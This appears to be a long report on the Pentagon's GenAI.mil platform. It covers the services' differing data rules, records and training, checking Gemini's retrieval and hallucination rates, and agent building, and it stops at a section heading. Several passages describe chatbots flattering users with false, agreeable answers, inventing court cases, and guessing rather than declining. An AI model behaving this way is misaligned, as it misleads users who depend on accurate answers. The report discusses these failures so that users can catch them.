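The Navy gave the firmest instructions. A memo of 28 January required all Navy organizations to move to the platform by 30 April, according to *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026). Commands had 15 days to tell a new GenAI Task Force about every generative AI tool they ran or planned. The Navy allowed CUI but barred personal and health data. That ban was still in the Navy's guidance on 31 August, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

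The Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, so the memo also covers Marines. But a week earlier, the Corps had said they could keep using CamoGPT and other approved systems. The two services may also have had different rules on personal data by November. If the new authorization applies to the platform, it should cover sailors too, but the Navy isn't known to have told them so.

The Army's main published rules are older than GenAI.mil. In the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), Garciga told staff to follow existing privacy law, collect as little data as possible and write prompts that don't expose sensitive information, but he didn't list forbidden categories. Since 2024 the Army has also asked staff to label any document they write wholly or partly with generative AI.

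The Air Force told its staff to switch to GenAI.mil but isn't known to have published an order on how to use it. It had barred personal data from its old chatbot, NIPRGPT, in that tool's FAQ. In June 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) revised its procedures for reporting breaches of electronic personal data. Those procedures would probably apply if an airman improperly uploaded a file containing personal data.

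| Service | Standing of GenAI.mil | Personal data | Other published duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | Main platform, with other approved tools still allowed | Barred in January 2026; 36 categories allowed by November | Check all output; get approval before buying or building another tool |
| Navy | Mandatory, with a move by 30 April 2026 | Barred, as of August 2026 | Report existing and planned AI tools |
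| Army | Endorsed, with older tools kept | Use as little as possible | Keep records; label AI-assisted documents |
| Air Force and Space Force | Main platform | No published rule for GenAI.mil; barred on NIPRGPT | Report breaches of personal data |
| Coast Guard | Available, but not the main tool | Set out in internal rules | Read the rules and take two courses before use |

Someone who moves from an Army headquarters to a Navy one still uses the same website but may have to follow different rules. The Pentagon could prevent this by publishing one list of permitted data for everyone.

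### Drafting a performance review

Performance reviews were among troops' first uses of GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop. A Marine captain reviewing a sergeant, for example, might want Gemini to turn her name, her rank, notes on her work and last year's review into clear prose.

The January order allowed users to upload CUI but prohibited personal data, and the captain's file contained both. The two categories often overlap, since the government's official list of CUI categories includes military personnel records. The sensible reading is that the ban was an exception to the permission, so he could upload CUI unless it identified someone. An officer who remembered only that the site was "approved for CUI" would have wrongly concluded that he could upload the file.

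He could have worked around the ban by writing "the sergeant" in his prompt and adding her name afterward in his own document. This works well enough for someone with a common job, but if she was the unit's only dog handler, the description would identify her without a name.

Under the November list, he can include her name, rank and military records. The rules are less clear if she missed three months of training after surgery, because the list permits "medical information" but forbids "protected health information". The most likely explanation is that health privacy law deals mainly with records from clinics and insurers. In that case, he could mention her medical leave but couldn't paste in a page from her medical file. He can avoid the problem by leaving her health out of the prompt, since Gemini doesn't need it to describe her work. A Navy lieutenant with the same task in August would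 still have had to remove the name.

These rules cover what the captain may upload, not whether he should use AI for the review at all. In Small Wars Journal, Burke argued that some subordinates would rather have no feedback than feedback from a machine, even if it was accurate. He also expected complaints to inspectors general about biased AI systems. The captain can reasonably use Gemini to tidy his sentences, but he should judge the sergeant's performance himself, because he has watched her work.

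### Combining unclassified facts

In another office, a planner wants a single timeline for an upcoming troop movement. She pastes in a fuel order, some hotel bookings, a port's opening hours and a notice canceling leave. Each document is unclassified, but together they show which unit is leaving, from where and in which week, and that may be secret. The Air Force warned NIPRGPT users about this problem, which is called classification by compilation.

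The Semper Admin Portal advises Marines to check the marking on their source material, but this usual precaution doesn't help the planner, because all of her documents are marked correctly. The banner doesn't help either, because she has no classified document to keep off the site. She needs to check the operation's security classification guide, in which officials list the facts, and sometimes the combinations of facts, that they consider secret. If the guide doesn't answer the question, she should ask her security manager before she pastes anything.

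The planner could make the same mistake by typing the timeline into an ordinary document on NIPRNet. But even if she asks Gemini only for a summary, the answer may include a departure date that she hadn't worked out and that none of her sources gave. The Marine Corps tells users to check output for errors, but she also has to consider whether a correct answer reveals too much.

If the combination is secret, the work belongs on SIPRNet, where GenAI.mil wasn't yet available. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September 2026 that the department would bring frontier models to its secret and top secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Until then, a planner without access to CamoGPT on SIPRNet would have to build the timeline by hand, and might be tempted to use the unclassified site instead.

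### Prompts as government records

Federal employees have to keep records of official business, and members of the public can ask for many of them under the Freedom of Information Act. In his August 2025 memo, Garciga required the owners of Army AI systems to keep "all user interactions", including prompts and answers, as official records. But he also told them to work out which parts of each exchange qualify as records. The safest way to follow both instructions is to keep everything and sort it later, which could mean storing a lot of trivial chat.

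A year later, the National Archives took a narrower view for the whole government. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to agencies in August 2026, says that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what people then do with it, such as relying on it for a decision, sharing it with colleagues or saving it in an agency system.

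In one example, an employee asks an AI system some early questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses or shares the answers. Those chats are probably not records. In another example, a security office suspects an employee of misusing the system, so it saves a log of his activity and uses it in an investigation, which makes the log a record.

Agencies can destroy an AI record as soon as it stops being useful if it is needed for less than 180 days and has no legal or financial purpose. They can destroy a record used only to produce a later one once the later one exists. The National Archives wrote that "the fact that AI was used is secondary," and the finished document follows the normal rules for its type, whether it is an email or a final report.

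The captain's finished review is a record and goes into the usual file. His rough drafts probably aren't records if he shows them to nobody. The planner's timeline probably is a record if she circulates it, and she should also save her prompt if it explains why she left out a particular port.

It is less clear who must save the chats. Garciga's memo assigns most of the work to the owners of an AI system or application, but it applies to Army organizations, and GenAI.mil belongs to an office outside the Army. Soldiers shouldn't assume that someone else is preserving their chats as Army records, even though the site keeps a history of them. They should save anything important in their unit's official files. When NIPRGPT closed, airmen who had left finished work there learned that they couldn't rely on the site to keep it.

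Burke advised users not to tell GenAI.mil anything they wouldn't want to read in the *New York Times*. His advice slightly exaggerates the risk of publication, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information and much personal information, but following it is still a good habit on a government system that logs activity.

### Who received training

The free training the department promised at launch hadn't reached the people who talked to DefenseScoop a week later. One defense official gave the example of a setting, on by default, that let Gemini draw on stored web pages when it answered. Users could turn it off, but the official said the average user wouldn't know to look for it or understand why it mattered.

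The published figures on training are rough. Parameter, a news site, reported that 26,000 people had been trained when the platform had 1.2 million users, or about 2%, but no known official source confirms this. According to DefenseScoop, Michael said in June 2026 that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. That was about 3% of the 1.5 million people who had used the platform by then.

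The comparison is a little unfair to the department. Some people will have read the online material without signing up for a course, and others had learned on NIPRGPT or CamoGPT. Many of the 1.5 million may also have logged in once and never returned. Michael said they were using AI "every day", but in September, when there were 1.7 million users, Mazol estimated that only about half a million used it daily. Even if all 50,000 sign-ups had come from that group, nine in ten daily users would not have signed up, and some of those who did may not have finished their course.

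The waiting list suggests that a lack of places, rather than a lack of interest, limited training. In August 2026 a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma drew more people than its rooms could hold, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. The workshop's smaller sessions covered prompt writing, agents and model behavior.

Google and OpenAI supply some of the training. Air University, the Air Force's center for professional education, invites staff to book the companies' free courses through GenAI.mil. The companies know their products best, but they also want people to use them more, so someone who doesn't sell the products should teach staff when not to use them.

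The Marine Corps is the only service known to require all its members to take an AI course. Its *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* orders all active and reserve Marines to finish the course by 31 December 2026 and encourages civilian employees to take it. The course is online and lasts about 45 minutes, according to Task & Purpose. A spokesman, Maj. Hector Infante, said it emphasized "AI awareness and practical application rather than technical expertise". A brief course for everyone probably prevents more basic mistakes than a long one for 3% of users. The late deadline is a bigger weakness than the short length, because a Marine could use GenAI.mil for more than a year before having to take the course.

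The Coast Guard required courses before granting access, but none covered AI. The Army's annual training has a similar gap. Its required subjects include operations security, CUI and records management, which would help the planner recognize a dangerous combination of facts but wouldn't teach her how language models make mistakes.

A year after the launch, the Pentagon still had no common minimum standard for AI training. On 7 December 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on "very basic" requirements.

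### Whether the rules for a web browser are enough

Michael's comparison of AI with a web browser holds for misuse of a work computer, though he didn't present browser rules as all the department needed. The Marine Corps had already treated the two alike in *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which applied existing policies on government information systems to the monitoring of Marines' AI use. The National Archives' example of the security log also treats AI activity much like internet activity.

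In the same message, however, the Corps wrote that generative AI poses "unique challenges" for privacy, security and control over its output, which can be misleading. It had issued separate guidance for this reason. Network administrators can't block false answers the way they block a gambling site.

The larger difference is that a chatbot writes text that its user passes on. Someone misled by a bad web page still has to write his own memo, and he may notice the problem as he does so. With GenAI.mil, he can paste a finished paragraph into an official document in seconds. Staff asked DefenseScoop whether they should use the tool for weather analyses before drone flights, or for the worksheets that identify hazards at a rifle range. The people at the range don't see the chatbot's answer, so they can't check it, and they may never learn that a chatbot wrote part of the worksheet.

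A chatbot is more like a new assistant who writes quickly and well but sometimes makes things up. An office would forbid that assistant to misuse the computer, but would also decide which jobs to hand over, who reviews the drafts and which documents need a second reader. The department's published rules leave almost all of these decisions to the individual user. Caleb Withers, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "there's a risk of overconfidence" in these systems. He recommended training, common sense and protocols, but browser rules provide only some of the protocols.

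### Who answers for an error

The Marine Corps made the user accountable for "any products derived from the system". In 2024 the Army had told its staff that they weren't automatically responsible for what a tool produced, but were responsible for any product or decision they made with its help. In practice the two rules lead to much the same result. Under either one, a user is responsible for a false regulation in Gemini's output only if he uses it, for example by putting it in a memo.

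Service members are also subject to military law. Tully Legal's *Generative AI at the DoW* argues that, although the Uniform Code of Military Justice doesn't mention AI, several of its articles cover negligent, reckless or unauthorized use of government systems. The firm has an interest in making that risk sound serious, and an honest mistake in a routine memo is unlikely to end in a court-martial, though entering classified information could. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) reminded members with professional licenses that they must follow their licensing bodies' rules when they use AI, so a lawyer is still responsible for filing a case that a chatbot invented.

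The department told people to use the tool every day well before it had trained most of them. This weakens the argument for holding users responsible, which is that they know what they asked for, see the answer first and can decide not to use it. A clerk who has never heard that models invent sources is less to blame than the supervisor who told her to use one to save time. The Marine Corps' order does not mention the responsibility of supervisors, the officials who run the platform or Google.

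Several people also handle most official documents. Suppose a corporal drafts the safety worksheet for a rifle range with Gemini, a sergeant reads it quickly and a lieutenant signs it. If the worksheet leaves out a hazard and someone is hurt, the corporal is accountable as the user, and the lieutenant is also accountable for approving it. The Army's labeling rule would help the lieutenant because he would know which documents to read more slowly. The Marine Corps' January order has no such rule.

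An investigator would then want to know whether the model omitted the hazard or the corporal deleted it. Typing the same request again wouldn't settle this, because these tools, which the Marine Corps called "non-deterministic", can give a different answer each time. The investigator would need the original chat, and the corporal may be the only person who saved it.

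## Checking what Gemini writes

Every user of GenAI.mil has a duty to check its answers, but how to do so depends on where an answer came from. Gemini can draw on its training, web pages or files the user has uploaded, and may combine them in a single reply. A wrong date copied from an old web page looks the same as one the model made up, but the user can trace only the copied date to a source.

### From question to answer

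Suppose a lieutenant uploads a 200-page range regulation and asks who may run a rifle range. In a typical system for retrieval-augmented generation, software splits the regulation into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then selects the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The model receives those passages with the question and uses both to write its answer. If the file is short, the software may include the whole text instead.

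Web grounding works in much the same way, with a search index in place of the uploaded file. Gemini turns the request into search queries, receives text from matching web pages and bases its answer on that text. Software developers who use Google's service must display the queries with the answer, according to Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*. A defense official told DefenseScoop that Gemini on GenAI.mil places citation markers next to web content. Queries and markers can help readers retrace the search.

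The search can find the wrong passage. Imagine that page 12 of the regulation lets a sergeant run a rifle range, but page 90 requires an officer if anyone fires a machine gun. A question about who may run a range closely matches page 12, and the search may miss page 90. If it does, the model's answer will match page 12 but be wrong for a day that includes machine guns. Opening the cited passage won't reveal the mistake, so the lieutenant also has to search the regulation for exceptions.

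A search can also return a poor source on the right subject. A public website may carry an edition of a manual that the Army replaced years ago, or a study guide that loosely paraphrases the manual. Some current military publications aren't on the public web, so a web search may find only substitutes.

The model can depart from even a good source while writing. It may turn "should" into "must", drop an "unless", or add a sentence from its training that none of the passages supports. The defense official who spoke to DefenseScoop said officials comparing models for military work focused on how much "editorializing and stylistic influence" each one added. A citation marker shows only that the system retrieved a page, so the reader has to open the page to check whether it supports the sentence.

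### The dispute over web content

The War Department said in its launch release that Gemini was grounded in Google Search "to ensure outputs are reliable" and that this "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations, but it gave no measurements. *Grounding API*, part of Google Cloud's technical documentation, says only that connecting a model to particular sources "reduces the chances of inventing content". An answer with no invented content can still be unreliable, because the model may have repeated a mistake from a web page.

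About a week after the launch, the defense official told DefenseScoop that Gemini appeared to draw on stored web content unless users turned this off, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The official accepted that Google had probably favored more authoritative sites, but argued that people working on critical military products need sources they can verify and don't want a model to add uncontrolled material to what it learned in training.

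This is partly convincing, because someone writing a maintenance procedure needs the current technical manual, and an answer assembled from web pages may mix in advice for a different vehicle. But turning the web off doesn't limit answers to controlled material. Saltsman, the Army veteran who sells AI to the military, pointed out in the same article that customers can't see what most commercial models were trained on. An answer from the web at least comes with a page the user can open. For some questions, such as a port's current opening hours, the web is also a better source than the model's training or any manual. The official gave no examples of wrong answers, so "in any context" has no more published evidence than the department's promise of reliability.

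A Google representative didn't answer DefenseScoop's specific questions but said that GenAI.mil used "multimodal" retrieval, which can handle images as well as text, and linked to a document about how Google curates its index. DefenseScoop didn't name the document, but Google Cloud describes an index of this kind on its page about Web Grounding for Enterprise. That index covers a subset of what is available on Google Search. Google selects the content automatically to suit customers in health care, finance and the public sector, and updates fast-changing pages every six hours and the whole index every day.

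This only partly meets the official's objection. Selecting pages to suit an industry doesn't ensure that they are correct, and a daily update will copy an outdated manual again if it is still online. Google presents the restricted index mainly as a way for customers to meet strict data rules, since the service doesn't log their queries. Google Cloud recommends full Google Search for customers who want the highest quality and the most recent information.

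GenAI.mil may not use full Google Search, despite the wording of the launch release. Google Cloud's guidance for government customers at Impact Level 4 lists the restricted index as authorized. Its chapter on disabling features that lack authorization explains how to turn off grounding in Google Search. GenAI.mil runs at Level 5 and its arrangements may differ, but the official's description of stored web pages sounds more like the restricted index.

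Administrators can block grounding in Google Search for every request by changing one policy value, according to Google Cloud's Level 4 guidance. This is a stronger control than the setting that users can change, but it would be too restrictive for GenAI.mil, where many people have good reasons to look things up.

It would be better to turn web access off by default and put a visible switch beside the chat window, so that new users bring in outside material only if they choose to. The disadvantage is that someone who asks about a recent event without turning on web access could get an outdated answer and not know why. The complaint about the default dates from December 2025, and the Pentagon may have changed the setting since.

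### Documents the user has chosen

Users can avoid much of this problem by uploading the right document. They then know which edition the model has and can look up anything that seems odd. It helps to ask Gemini to answer only from the attached file, quote the sentence it relied on and give the page number. Users can then search the file for the quotation in a few seconds. If the search finds nothing, the model has altered the sentence or made it up, unless the file is a scan without searchable text.

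Even when told to use only the uploaded file, Gemini may fill gaps from its training. The instruction also doesn't help if the user chooses the wrong file. A faithful summary of a 2015 manual will be wrong wherever the Army has since changed the rules, even though its quotations and page numbers are accurate. If two uploaded documents contradict each other, the user has to know which one takes precedence.

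This was easier on the older military tools, which had shared collections, than on GenAI.mil, where Rugge and Schaeffer had to upload files again for each query in January 2026. Each upload is another chance to pick an outdated version. By the spring, users could attach reference documents to an agent, but ordinary chats still had no memory of one another, as Schaeffer wrote in DefenseScoop. The model could therefore misuse a term in a new chat even after a user had corrected it in an earlier one.

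### How often Gemini guesses

When a model has no source to work from, it can either decline to answer or guess. Ordinary tests count only correct answers, so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that subtracts points for wrong answers and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance of AI models.

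The October 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* include two of Google's newest models. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%, the lowest of any model listed. Both ran at their "high" setting, which lets a model do more reasoning before it answers.

These figures are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. The company calculates the rate this way:

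hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate describes only what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

The company also publishes a net score, which rises with correct answers and falls with incorrect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, the highest of any model. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, then out of every 100 questions Carbon answered about 59 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Users don't need to worry much about the questions Carbon declined, but roughly one in 14 of the 64 or so it answered outright was wrong, and users can't tell from the score which answers those were.

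Applying any of this to GenAI.mil requires knowing which Gemini model it runs. Gizmodo's *Pete Hegseth Chooses Google Gemini to Lead the First Front* identified the launch model as Gemini 3, though the Pentagon's release did not name a version. The site added Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had announced 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash. Schaeffer confirmed both upgrades when he tested the site.

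There is no known announcement that Gemini 4 has reached GenAI.mil, so the 11% and 4% figures shouldn't be quoted as GenAI.mil's error rates. Users may be able to tell whether it has by checking the model menu, since Google Cloud lists model choice among the features authorized at Level 4.

The models known to be on the site probably guessed more. In March 2026, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that preview versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash answered 55% and 54% of questions correctly. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and the third lowest was 25%, so both Gemini models must have answered wrongly at least a quarter of the time when they didn't have the right answer.

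Gemini 3 Pro, the larger of the Gemini 3 models available around the launch, usually gave a false answer rather than declining when it lacked the right one. The preview version answered 54% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 88% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 40 of every 100 questions. The company that runs the test has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable.

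The test also differs from most work on GenAI.mil. Models answer factual questions from memory in fields such as law, health, business and software, and there is no category for military doctrine. The results are most relevant to someone who types "What does the regulation require?" without attaching the regulation. They are little help in judging how accurately Gemini summarizes a file.

Another test on the company's site is closer to staff work. It uses 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, and graders compare each document with its source material. According to Artificial Analysis, a document gets no credit if it contains one serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The Pentagon could build a similar test from real orders, training plans and safety worksheets, and publish the results for each model on GenAI.mil.

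Users can also expose some guesses by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing the answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a model for a researcher's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Answers that agree may still be wrong, because the model may have learned a mistake that appears on many websites.

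### Whether people notice the mistakes

Professionals sometimes miss false statements that they could easily have checked. Burke's article in Small Wars Journal describes two New York lawyers whom a judge sanctioned in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers know how to find out in minutes whether a case exists, but that expertise doesn't help if they never look it up.

Burke thought chatbots also encourage this by flattering their users. Researchers call the tendency sycophancy, and it includes giving false information that fits what the user seems to want. Gemini is more likely to describe a plan as low risk if an officer asks it to confirm that than if the officer asks what could go wrong.

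Burke worried most about senior officers. He cited early research from business suggesting that executives use AI more than their staff do, and an Army War College study that found senior Army leaders less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views. A general already surrounded by people who agree with him now has an AI tool that also agrees with him. This is plausible, but Burke combined findings from different groups and had no data on how generals use GenAI.mil.

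Withers, the researcher who warned of overconfidence, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these systems "in some cases can be quite unreliable". Uneven performance may be harder to deal with than consistently poor performance, because someone who finds no mistakes in ten answers will probably read the eleventh less carefully. A reservist told DefenseScoop that the chatbot "feels like a friend", and he thought users needed reminding that it could be wrong.

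The infantry corporal who used Gemini for his company's procedures insisted on proofreading and fact-checking, without having to be taught to be suspicious. His account is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how many mistakes he missed, since he would have corrected any he noticed.

Instructors at a military school could measure this by planting ten mistakes in a training plan and counting how many officers find when they review it. Telling half the officers that AI wrote the plan would show whether the warning makes a difference. A third group could write the same plan without AI, to show how many mistakes people make in the work GenAI.mil replaces.

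More people read some of the documents that staff now draft with AI, including the reports to Congress described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Extra readers help only if at least one of them checks the sources. If each assumes that someone else has done so, a false figure can pass through several offices unnoticed.

### A worksheet for a rifle range

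Suppose a sergeant asks Gemini to prepare a risk assessment worksheet for 40 soldiers firing rifles on a range one July afternoon. Such a worksheet usually lists each hazard, rates how likely and serious it is, names a precaution (called a control), and rates the remaining risk. Gemini returns a neat page covering heat, hearing damage, ricochets and careless weapon handling.

| What to check | What to compare it with | How easy a mistake is to see |
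|---|---|---|
| Unit, date and number of soldiers | The training schedule | Easy for anyone in the unit |
| Terms and risk ratings | The service's current form and its instructions | Easy for someone who knows the form |
| Cited regulations | The current edition, open at the cited paragraph | Obvious once someone looks, invisible until then |
| Distances and danger areas | The range's rules for the exact weapon and ammunition | Hard, because a figure for other ammunition looks normal |
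| Controls, such as a medic or a spare radio | The duty roster and the equipment list | Hard, because the sentence reads well even if no medic is coming |
| Risk remaining after each control | The reader's own judgment of what the control would do | Hard, because a rating of "low" is welcome news |
| Missing hazards | A separate list and a call to the range staff | Hardest, because there is nothing on the page to notice |

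The most obvious mistakes may do the least harm. Missing doctrinal terms can confuse people from another unit, but a supervisor would soon notice the omission, as the reservist did in his 60-day training plans. But a wrong danger area could put someone in the line of fire, and the number may look reasonable.

Suppose a construction crew is working behind the range that week. Gemini won't have that information unless the sergeant mentions it or uploads a notice. It can write a good worksheet for an ordinary rifle range and still leave out the most serious danger at this one. Asking ChatGPT or Grok, which the Pentagon added later, for a second opinion wouldn't help, because they wouldn't have the information either.

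The sergeant should therefore write his own list of hazards before he reads Gemini's, ideally after visiting the range or calling the people who run it. Once he has read a tidy list, he'll find it harder to think of what's missing. Comparing the two can also improve his own list, because Gemini's may include something he missed, such as soldiers taking medicine that makes them sensitive to heat.

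Next he should open every regulation the draft cites and check each number and its unit against the source. If the model has copied a figure in feet but labeled it as meters, the distance will be dangerously wrong. He should also write down the name of the person responsible for each control. If he can't name the medic, for example, that control isn't in place, and he has to raise the risk rating that was lowered because of it.

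The last check should be on the document that the lieutenant will sign, not in the chat window. Schaeffer tested GenAI.mil for DefenseScoop in spring 2026 and found that it often failed to format tables and couldn't produce a spreadsheet at all, so users had to copy the text across by hand. A copying mistake can put the control for heat next to the hazard of ricochets.

If the worksheet is good, the sergeant will want to keep it and upload it the next time his unit fires. This saves time and gives Gemini an example to follow. But the next shoot may be in January, with different ammunition and no construction crew, and Gemini may copy July's hazards along with the format.

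## Building agents for repeated work

A sergeant who fills in the same range worksheet every month can save his instructions and reference files as an agent, so that he doesn't have to type and upload them again. On 10 March 2026 Google added a tool for this, Agent Designer, to GenAI.mil. It requires no programming, and the Pentagon's technology office offered it to all three million personnel at once in the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. (The site's version of ChatGPT has a similar feature called custom GPTs.)

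### How an agent differs from a chat

In a chat, the user types a request, reads the answer and decides what to ask next. An agent has standing instructions, often with documents attached, and can take several steps before returning a result. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) explains that some agents can also act on other systems, for example by answering emails or updating software.

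The agents on GenAI.mil were more limited. When Schaeffer tested them in the spring of 2026, they couldn't read or answer anyone's email. 9to5Google compared Agent Designer to Gems, the customized chatbots in Google's consumer product. Many of the Pentagon's agents are probably saved prompts with a few files attached. These are still useful, because a clerk who has never learned to write a good prompt can use one that a colleague has improved.

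The Pentagon and Google again promoted the product differently. The Pentagon's announcement said that analysts could turn controlled images into memos and that comptrollers, who manage budgets, could "build apps to analyze financial data". *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) suggested agents for drafting award submissions and breaking projects into checklists. 9to5Google reported that the tool came with eight ready-made agents. By April, some of the most popular agents drafted after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require.

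### How to build one

A user can start by describing the job in ordinary words, and Gemini writes a first version of the agent. The user can then ask for changes in a chat pane or edit the settings in a second pane, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Designer*.

The most important part of an agent is its instructions, which tell the model what to do, in what order, and what to leave out. Google Cloud advises builders to set limits on length and tone, and to tell Gemini to ask them questions while it drafts the agent, in case they forgot to mention something. Builders also choose a Gemini model, a fast one for simple lookups or a more capable one for comparing long documents. For a longer job, they can add subagents, each handling one step. An agent for after-action reports could have one subagent that puts events in order and another that drafts the lessons. Builders can test the agent in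 a preview tab before they launch it, and can schedule it to run at set times.

They can also upload reference files. Google's software gives the model these files in full at every turn of the conversation, up to a combined 800,000 tokens, or roughly 600,000 English words. This removes the risk that a search will select the wrong passage, though the model can still overlook a sentence in so much text. For documents longer than about 100 pages, Google Cloud recommends a connected data store, which is a searchable collection kept outside the agent.

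All this describes the commercial product, and GenAI.mil's version may have fewer features. Google has since renamed the commercial product, according to Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*. Until DISA clears the connectors to Google Drive and Microsoft 365, a unit that keeps its regulations in a shared folder on either service has to upload each new edition to its agent by hand.

### What the counts mean

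Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, expected users to build a handful of agents. They built more than 40,000 in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored. By mid-April the total had passed 103,000. Later that month, Jacob Glassman, an official in Michael's office, put the figure at 100,000 in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

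In June the CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" of agents. In July, Edwards (2026) reported "more than 100,000", which was probably an old figure. Defense One later reported more than half a million, about one agent for every three people who had ever used the site.

These numbers count all the agents people have created, including any that their builders tried once and forgot. The only published figures on use come from an anonymous official, who told Breaking Defense in mid-April that people had used the agents in more than 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once.

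1,100,000 sessions ÷ 103,000 agents ≈ 11 sessions per agent

Use could have been very uneven, even with an average of 11 sessions per agent. If 1,000 popular agents accounted for half of the sessions, the other 102,000 would have averaged only about five each, and some of those may have been the builders' own tests.

The official also put use at about 180,000 sessions a week, but 1.1 million sessions in less than five weeks averages more than 220,000 a week. Use had probably fallen after the first rush, unless the official calculated the two figures differently. At 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent ran less than twice a week.

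There is no public count of the agents that anyone has used more than once. The CDAO could address this by publishing how many agents at least two people used in the past month.

### Who maintains and reviews them

Each agent has one owner. In the commercial product, only an administrator can transfer an agent, and only if the owner has already shared it, according to Google Cloud. Colleagues with access can run the agent but not edit it. Service members usually change posts every few years, so a unit can easily lose the only person who can correct its agent. After a transfer, any schedule stays off until the new owner turns it on, which gives that person a reason to check the agent.

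By default, owners can share an agent with anyone in their organization without approval, according to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*. Administrators can require a review, but the steps Google describes cover who gets access, not whether the agent works. The Pentagon hasn't published which setting it uses, but its announcement promised that users could share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", which suggests that no approval is needed.

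Sharing an agent can also expose documents. Anyone who can use the agent can ask about the files its owner uploaded, even without permission to open them. If a contracting officer uploaded companies' old bids as examples, a colleague with no right to see the prices could ask the agent for them.

Officials have answered questions about safety in general terms. Robert Malpass, one of Stanley's deputies, praised a team working "tirelessly" on testing AI workflows, but Breaking Defense's article doesn't name any agents the team had tested. The anonymous official pointed to the agents' Level 5 authorization, which covers data security, not accuracy. On launch day staff could register for an Agent Designer course, according to DVIDS's *GenAI Excite Day* (2026), a photo caption from the military's media service, but they could also start building agents that day without taking it.

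### Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and GAMECHANGER

In May 2026 the CDAO set up the GenAI.mil Task Force as a 180-day pilot (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). Its leaders, Army Capt. Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Capt. Anthony McHugh, placed technical experts inside operational units. At Fort Bragg, North Carolina, the experts worked with the 82nd Airborne Division, whose paratroopers deploy at short notice, and with its parent headquarters, XVIII Airborne Corps.

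The agents there cut workflows from days to minutes, according to a post by Michael's office described in Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026). The office isn't known to have said which workflows these were or whether the minutes included checking the results. Cutting days of waiting for a form in someone's inbox is also different from cutting days of work.

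An expert who sits with a unit can see where its work slows down, which a general course can't offer. But the 82nd may be an unusually easy place to start. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* reported that one of the division's intelligence battalions had built its own software. In July, the task force also taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents, according to the caption of a Navy photo in DefenseScoop. Counting from the announcement, the 180 days ended in mid-November, and the CDAO isn't known to have published any results.

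At Fort Hood, Texas, the 418th Contracting Support Brigade introduced three agents on 8 April. One helps with market research reports, which show what companies can supply. Another helps write performance work statements, which set out the results a contractor must achieve, and the third reviews those statements. Contract specialists and the units that need the work done can use all three, according to DVIDS's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (2026). Other Army contracting offices can adapt the text of the agents' instructions to their own templates.

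The brigade says the agents improve speed, quality and compliance with the rules, but it gives no test results. The drafting and reviewing agents both run on Gemini, so if the model misinterprets a rule, the first agent may write a mistake that the second passes. A unit could use both agents before a specialist sees the statement, so the specialist still needs to read it independently.

GAMECHANGER was built to find the right policy among more than 50,000 defense documents. When the CDAO moved it to GenAI.mil in June, the office closed the old application the same day and gave users a trial version of the search, starting with Gemini. It expected the full version later that summer. People who relied on the old search had to use an unfinished replacement from the first day, though the CDAO could have kept both running until the new one was ready.

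The move could still help people who build agents. If their agents can search GAMECHANGER's collection, one office can replace an outdated policy for everyone, and thousands of owners won't have to update their own copies. The CDAO said it was integrating the data into its AI platforms but didn't say whether users' own agents could reach it. If written answers replace lists of search results, users will also lose an easy way to see when several policies cover the same subject.

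### An agent that checks a statement of work

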